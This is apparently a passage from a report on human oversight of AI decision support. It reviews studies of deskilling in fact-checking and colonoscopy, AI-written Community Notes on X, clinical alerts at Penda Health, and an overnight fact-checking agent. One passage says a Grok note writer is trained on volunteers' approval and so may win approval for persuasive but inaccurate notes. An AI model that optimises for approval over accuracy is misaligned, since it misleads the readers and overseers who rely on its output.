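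The self-searchers' results are harder to explain, because their scores barely changed. Those who returned scored 75.8% when they could search the web and 77.1% when they were supposed to judge without any tool. The new claims don't seem to have been much easier, because the control group scored only three points higher on them than in the first session. Either a single session taught people to do without the web, or some of them searched again. The second seems more likely, since the earlier session had asked them to search and it is hard to stop people from opening another tab during an online survey. Continuing to search would be a good habit, but it would mean that the 77.1% doesn't measure how well they judge unaided.

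"Searching alone" may not have meant working without AI either. The instructions allowed any tool, which includes ChatGPT, and the researchers did not record what people consulted. This group reportedly saw the same claims as the others, but the paper's sample task is about drug arrests, which is not among the ten listed claims. A new experiment that assigned people to all four groups at the same time and logged their searches in both sessions would remove most of these doubts.

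### Four weeks of conversations about fake news

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) followed 67 people through three sessions, two weeks apart. In each session, people judged whether four news headlines with pictures, half of them fake, were real. They discussed each item with a chatbot built on GPT-4o and instructed to persuade them of the right answer, then judged it again. Finally, they judged new items by themselves.

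Accuracy rose by an average of 21 points during the conversations. The paper's main finding is that unaided accuracy fell by 15.3 points over the four weeks, measured from just after the week 0 conversations to just after the week 4 conversations. The baseline was therefore people's accuracy after they had already used the chatbot once.

People's judgements at the start of each session, before the chatbot appeared, are a better guide to lasting skill. These were 6.8 points less accurate in week 4 than in week 0, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. The data are therefore compatible with a serious decline or no decline, but it is unlikely that people learned much. Rani and colleagues suggest that the larger fall came partly from tiredness or short-lived dependence on the chatbot, and that people partly recovered between sessions. In their abstract, they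 go further and warn that AI may degrade detection in the long term.

Nobody in the study went through the same sessions without AI, so accuracy may have fallen after the conversations because people grew bored, or because the later items were harder, as the researchers divided 49 items among the three sessions. Almost all of the fall was on fake items, while accuracy on real ones stayed about level. If people had merely started calling more items real, their accuracy on real items should have risen.

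Eighteen of the 67 participants doubted the chatbot at first and later credited it with teaching them. The accuracy figures are averages for the whole group, so they don't show that these 18 became worse. However, people's impression that they have learned something is weak evidence that they have.

The researchers also looked for conversation styles that might teach better. People tended to be better at spotting fakes by themselves afterwards when the chatbot had asked guiding questions (a correlation of 0.29, p = 0.047), but this was one of many correlations calculated, so it may be due to chance. Althea's Exploratory mode also asked users for their views at every step, and its users did no better on new claims.

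The study can't show whether corrected beliefs lasted. Later sessions included two items from the session before, but the researchers left them out of the analysis.

### Colonoscopists before and after AI

Participants in both experiments were members of the public, who had no professional skill to lose. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, examinations of the large bowel with a camera. A common measure of a doctor's skill is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

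At the end of 2021, four Polish colonoscopy centres introduced an AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. They used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination did not change.

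Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the AI become less motivated and less focused without it. But the centres also got busier after Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed them to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, and the busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The fall in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but for more than a third of the patients they did not know the reason for the examination.

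The centres with the highest detection rates also had the largest falls. That could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the season as another possible cause.

Even on the "on" days, when doctors had the AI's help, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before it arrived. A change in patients would explain why the rate was lower on both kinds of day. Deskilling could explain it too, if the AI made up for only part of what the doctors had lost. The difference between 25.3% and 28.4% could also be due to chance.

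### Doctors who stopped using the AI

In a Norwegian trial, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). They counted examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
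|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better with the AI. After it was removed, their rate, adjusted for differences between patients, was about the same as before they used it, so they had neither clearly learned from it nor become worse. The experienced doctors' rates hardly changed.

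Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers tested them, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Other explanations are possible. The AI never improved the experienced Norwegians' detection, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose anything. Their trial also ignored polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, and the Polish doctors may have begun to miss small growths. The trial doesn't rule out a real decline either, because its margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall of about five points.

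Two other colonoscopy studies suggest that doctors learn from working with AI rather than lose skill. Pedersen and colleagues describe work by Okumura and others in which doctors' unaided detection did not decline over three years of using AI, and an editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this reassuring. But doctors also improve through ordinary practice over three years, which could hide a harmful effect of the AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI later performed better, but the study included only six doctors.

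### From lost skill to missed errors

None of these studies measured whether people who had lost some skill also overruled the AI less often when it was wrong. Althea made no known errors on its ten claims, Rani and colleagues had removed the six items that their chatbot misjudged, and the colonoscopy studies tested doctors with the AI switched off. An editor whose unaided judgement gets worse will probably also have a lower recovery rate, but how much lower may depend on the evidence she sees. Reading a council notice that mentions a leaking roof takes less skill than finding the notice, so an editor could lose much of her ability to search and still catch the error about the pool.

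A newspaper could test this with archived claims whose correct verdicts it knows. All its editors would first judge a set of claims unaided. A randomly chosen half would then use the tool for six months while the rest worked without it. At the end, everyone would judge new claims, some unaided and some with AI verdicts that included known errors. The newspaper would compare the two halves' accuracy on the unaided claims to see whether skill had declined, and the number of AI errors each half caught to see whether the decline mattered for oversight. With 1,000 unaided judgements in each half, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy would be about four percentage points, or somewhat more because each editor would make many of the judgements. The test could then detect a fall as large as the one in Poland, if the newspaper had enough editors and most of them stayed to the end.

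## Fact-checkers' accounts and systems in use

Professional fact-checkers choose their own claims and have no set of known correct answers to check their verdicts against. Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025), in *Show Me the Work*, interviewed ten fact-checkers with two to 12 years' experience about how they work and what they would need from an AI. Eight worked for fact-checking organisations and two were freelance journalists, and together they covered five continents. The interviews were in June and July 2024, so complaints about particular tools may be out of date. The fact-checkers' descriptions of their work may also differ from what they do in practice.

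### How fact-checkers reach a verdict

The fact-checkers find claims in trending posts and in tips from the public. A Nigerian editor described a weekly meeting where his team picks claims that are both popular and checkable. Six of the ten used AI to find claims, and most didn't much care how it worked, because a bad suggestion does little harm. The Nigerian editor noticed that one tool tended to pick out sentences with figures or words like "highest" and "lowest". If he is right, fact-checkers are more likely to miss a false claim that has neither, so an AI can influence their output even if it never proposes a verdict.

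Fact-checkers look for primary sources such as court documents, official statements and raw data. One avoided citing news reports because "media will provide interpretation". They also compare sources, and ask whether a dataset covers the right period or whether anyone has criticised its method. Automated systems often use Wikipedia or news articles and judge each document separately. When no document settles a claim, a fact-checker can phone an official or an academic. To help at that point, an AI would have to recognise that evidence is missing and specify what is needed.

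Several fact-checkers found it hard to explain how they finally decide, and one called it "instinct". But they seldom decide alone. At one Polish organisation, the whole team has to agree before an article appears, and an American journalist rechecked one story about seven times as its drafts changed. Most experiments on AI assistance test one person working alone, so they leave out these further checks. A colleague who goes back to the documents may catch an error that the first editor accepted from the AI.

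### What an explanation would have to contain

The fact-checkers wanted an AI to name its sources and point to the exact passage or second of video that led to its verdict. They also wanted it to explain its search in their own terms, such as which accounts it looked at and which keywords it tried. Seven wanted to know who had built the tool and what data it was trained on, partly because many tools work badly with African accents or languages other than English.

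Fact-checkers expect the same openness of themselves. Their articles link to the evidence so that readers can repeat the check, and some avoid paid tools because readers couldn't use them. Nine of the ten fact-checkers talked about replicability and nine about verifying an AI's output, but only three talked about whether an explanation was faithful to the model. These counts come from open-ended conversations, not a survey, but they fit Fok and Weld's view that an explanation is useful if it lets a person check the answer.

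The fact-checkers reacted differently to confidence scores given without an explanation. One Polish fact-checker said that "70%" alone would make him more sceptical, but that he would welcome a reason, such as that a source's author had often had papers retracted. An Indian fact-checker who was half sure that an image was AI-generated said a tool's score made him more confident. Five of the ten cross-checked results, for example by running the same item through several AI detectors. This is sensible, though the detectors may make the same mistakes.

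Giving fact-checkers what they ask for may not improve their verdicts. Members of the same team later tested explanations of uncertainty on crowdworkers and found no clear effect on decisions. Warren and colleagues also cite an experiment in which written explanations helped lay people detect false information but did not help journalists.

Readers' trust is no better as a guide to accuracy. *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment led by Penn State University researchers, who showed 291 Americans six headlines in simulated social media posts, with fact-checks attributed either to an AI or to people. Some fact-checks cited contradicting evidence, some pointed to suspicious wording, and some gave no reason. Participants trusted the two kinds of fact-checker about equally, because they thought AI was objective but lacked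 human judgement, and the two beliefs cancelled out. They preferred some explanation to none. S. Shyam Sundar, one of the researchers, concludes that fact-checking will have to become fully automatic at some level because people can't keep up. The experiment measured how much people trusted the fact-checks, not whether they could tell good ones from bad, so it can't show whether such automation would be safe.

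### Notes that an AI writes and a crowd publishes

On X's Community Notes, volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. Since September 2025, outside developers and X's own team have been able to run AI note writers. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe the system and its largest AI writer, the Community Writer. They work for SpaceXAI, which built that writer, so the figures are the company's own. A note goes through these steps:

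1. Users request a note on a post, or ask X's chatbot Grok whether the post is true. X sorts posts into four feeds by how strong this demand is.
2. The Community Writer selects posts on which a note seems likely to succeed. Two versions of Grok research each post and write up to three drafts each.
3. Other models reject weak drafts. One, for example, compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited sources.
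4. The Community Writer submits the surviving note, which carries an AI label, and volunteers rate it as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful.
5. An algorithm looks for agreement among volunteers who usually disagree. If it finds enough, the note appears under the post for everyone on X.
6. Meanwhile, another model checks the ratings every minute and deletes notes that seem bound to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

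The algorithm uses matrix factorisation, according to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026). In its basic form, it explains each rating as a sum:

rating ≈ overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The algorithm infers each person's viewpoint from how they have rated other notes, so nobody has to state one. It then estimates the values that best fit all the ratings. A note needs a high value for helpfulness, which is the part of its ratings that viewpoint and leniency do not explain.

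Suppose there are two camps of raters, with viewpoints of −1 and +1, and everyone is equally lenient. In the first camp, 90% rate note A helpful, compared with 10% in the second. In both camps, 70% rate note B helpful. If 90 of the 100 raters come from the first camp, note A receives 82 helpful ratings and note B receives 70. But the algorithm attributes most of note A's support to its slant. It predicts that, at a neutral viewpoint of zero, 50% of raters would rate note A helpful and 70% would rate note B helpful, so note B scores higher.

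Miller and colleagues give figures for 2 to 29 June 2026. The Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those the algorithm published, while using only 22% of volunteers' ratings. The table shows what happened to its first attempts in each feed, from the posts with the most requests to those with the fewest.

| Feed | Posts with a draft | Posts with a submitted note | Posts with a published note | Published share of submitted |
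|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 6,938 | 1,969 | 206 | 10.5% |
| Large | 41,922 | 12,496 | 988 | 7.9% |
| XL | 69,857 | 14,124 | 1,361 | 9.6% |
| XXL | 76,787 | 8,981 | 946 | 10.5% |
| Total | 195,504 | 37,570 | 3,501 | 9.3% |

(A post may count more than once in the second column as it moves between feeds.)

Of the submitted notes, 9.3% were published. A note needs about ten ratings to be published, and over half of the undecided notes on Community Notes have fewer, so volunteers didn't necessarily think the unpublished notes were wrong. Human writers' notes are published 10.4% of the time, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because the human one leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings.

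### A crowd and a scoring rule

No single volunteer can publish a note by approving it or block it by objecting. Publication depends on the volunteers' ratings and the rule that combines them, which makes this a collective version of approving each verdict. The people who design the rule share authority over the decision, because changing the threshold would change which notes are published.

The AI also decides which of its drafts volunteers see. Its filters discarded about four in five, and volunteers could not recover any good notes among them. Volunteers still write their own notes. Of the posts with a published note, 30% had no AI proposal and 42% had no human one. Miller and colleagues interpret the 42% as a sign that volunteers saw the AI's note and were content with it. That may be true of some volunteers, but others may not have noticed the post, or may have stopped writing notes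 because the AI usually writes one first.

A larger problem is that notes are published because people approved of them, and people can approve of inaccurate notes. One of the two Grok models learned from data on which notes volunteers had found helpful, so its training rewards it for winning their approval. This works well if accurate notes win approval, but opposing camps can both approve a persuasive error if neither has the evidence to see it. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which 97% of notes about Covid-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. That is reassuring, but the study covers only one subject and dates from 2024, before AI writers were introduced.

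Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI note writer on X. The platform's algorithm published 13.1% of the AI's notes and 18.0% of the human ones. Yet the AI had a higher success rate than 84.7% of individual human writers, which is possible if a minority of skilled people write a large share of the human notes. The comparison may be unfair to the AI, because its notes arrived later and collected fewer ratings, which the algorithm penalises.

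The number of notes published each day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. AI writers probably account for much of this increase, but there was no version of X without them over the same year to compare against.

### An AI that comments after the clinician

At Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, the clinician first examines the patient and types her notes. A tool called AI Consult, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, then checks each part of the notes when she moves on to the next. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell marks advice she can ignore, and a red alert interrupts her until she acknowledges it. The red alert includes a reason and a suggested action, but she can keep her original decision. In an earlier version, clinicians had to ask for feedback, and they did so in only about 60% of visits.

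Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, report on 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave half of its clinicians access to an AI decision support tool. Independent doctors then checked the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits for errors, without knowing which clinicians had used AI.

| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI | Implied error rate without AI | Implied error rate with AI |
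|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 32% | 28% | 19% |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 13% | 57% | 49% |

(The last two columns follow from the relative reductions and the number of visits per error avoided.)

UCSF's *Editor's Pick* warns that such high starting rates and an unusual way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the benefit. The doctors also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error (kappa was between 0.22 and 0.29). They saw only the notes, which were longer in the AI group because the tool prompts clinicians to fill gaps. A clinician who asked about a symptom but didn't write it down would look careless, so part of the improvement may be better record-keeping. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

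Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group reported not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others (p = 0.23). About 60% of patients did not answer the call.

A later trial at Penda, with a different funder, looked at outcomes more closely. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the AI and 2.0% of the others. Adjusting for clinic and clinician reversed the direction of the difference, in favour of the AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), probably because the two groups' patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. Either way, the difference could be due to chance. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of failures but not a modest improvement.

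Experts again rated the AI group's notes higher, including the diagnoses and treatment plans recorded in them. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) presents this in its headline as improved decisions. Clinicians' decisions may have improved, but the evidence is still what they wrote down.

### What happened to ignored alerts

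Penda also ran the AI silently for clinicians without access, recording the alerts they would have seen. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert, so showing the alerts had made little difference. Penda then made the tool faster, coached clinicians and told each of them how their rate compared with their colleagues'. The share fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at about 40% among those who didn't.

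A clinician may leave an alert unresolved because she missed it or because she read it and rightly disagreed. Ranking clinicians by their unresolved alerts could therefore lead some of them to give in to wrong alerts. On average, though, the alerts were informative. Doctors found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended on red for treatment, 54% of those that ended on yellow and 34% of those that ended on green. The errors in green visits matter for any tool that flags only possible errors, because a clinician who takes the green tick as approval may not look for what the AI has missed.

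Clinicians with the tool also began to trigger fewer initial red alerts. The share of their visits with one fell from 45% to 35%, while the share for clinicians without the tool stayed between 45% and 50%. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign of learning. It may be, but clinicians could also have learned which details to type to avoid alerts, and nobody tested them with the tool switched off.

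Some deaths might have been prevented if clinicians had seen and acted on the AI's alerts. In the AI group, staff reported three cases in which following the AI would probably have prevented or reduced harm. In one, an infant died after the tool had repeatedly advised giving oxygen and rechecking the child's breathing. This happened in the early weeks, when alerts did not always display, so it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. In the group without access, a young adult with chest pain died after the AI had raised several red alerts that clinicians could not see. But a Penda clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that an alert had led her to refer a child with a heart defect she would otherwise have missed.

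In the later trial, Penda offered clinicians no extra incentives to follow the AI. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 91.8% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28.4% of cases. At least 439 of the 1,000 cases must therefore have involved sound advice that a clinician wrongly failed to follow in full. Under-reliance was the more common fault here, whereas people trusted the AI too much in most of the experiments with planted errors. The clinicians had already made their own decisions, and many had a queue of patients waiting.

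Clinicians who ignore most advice can still follow the bad part of it. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), a review of records from before the traffic-light design, found that clinicians' changes fully removed the risk in their initial notes in only 8.0% of visits. It also warns of "asymmetric adoption of harmful versus beneficial outputs".

### Eighty-two images overnight

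Mike Caulfield has spent eight years building automated fact-checkers. In November 2026, he collected 82 new photos from X, some real, some fake and some misleadingly captioned, and left an AI agent to check them overnight. In *Manual fact-checking is over*, Caulfield (2026) says he reviewed the results in the morning and found them far beyond what almost anyone could do by hand.

One picture supposedly showed the singers Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children, buying the video game *San Andreas* in 2004. The agent found a 2011 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years. It also identified Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind them and found an announcement that the Xbox edition would not reach North American shops until June 2005. Each fact is evidence against the claim, and a reader can check both from the links.

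This is close to what the fact-checkers in Warren's interviews had asked for, with a source for each statement and reasoning they could repeat. It also changes the person's job from investigating to auditing. They no longer have to think of looking at the shelf, only to confirm that the boxes are green and that the date is right. Auditing is faster, but it draws attention away from what the agent overlooked. Caulfield's agent couldn't read SynthID, an invisible watermark that marks some AI-generated images, so he ran that check himself on a couple of pictures. He knew about the gap because he had built the tool, but an editor who had bought it might not know.

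Caulfield says the results still need human validation, and expects that by the middle of 2027 every fact-checker will be supervising large batches of AI work. His report shows that one expert can already work this way. However, he chose the examples himself, and he doesn't give the number of errors or say how long the review took. Reviewing 82 pictures at five minutes each would take nearly seven hours. An editor with one hour would have about 44 seconds per picture, which is enough to read the agent's account but hardly enough to open its sources.

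### Missing answers and missing comparisons

| Record | Comparison group | How anyone judged correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Community Notes | Human writers, who choose different posts | Volunteers' ratings |
| Penda, 2025 | Clinicians without the tool | Doctors reading the notes |
| Penda, later trial | Clinicians without the tool | Expert review and follow-up calls |
| Caulfield's 82 images | None | His own review |

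Researchers can learn little from a log of an editor's decisions unless they know which verdicts were correct. If she changed 5% of the AI's verdicts, she may have corrected every error, or she may have changed correct verdicts and missed all the errors. Changes over time are also hard to interpret without a comparison group, because they may be due to different claims, more staff or a new model.

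In the field study *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers at two Nigerian clinics wrote a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Doctors on site examined and treated the same patients and assessed the plans without knowing which were the originals and which the revisions. Laboratory tests checked for common conditions. The researchers could therefore compare each plan, before and after the AI's advice, with evidence that did not come from the health worker's notes.

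A newspaper could save each editor's verdict before and after she sees the AI's, and ask a colleague who has seen none of these verdicts to investigate a random sample of the claims from scratch. The sample has to include claims on which the editor and the AI agreed, because otherwise the newspaper would miss the errors they both made.
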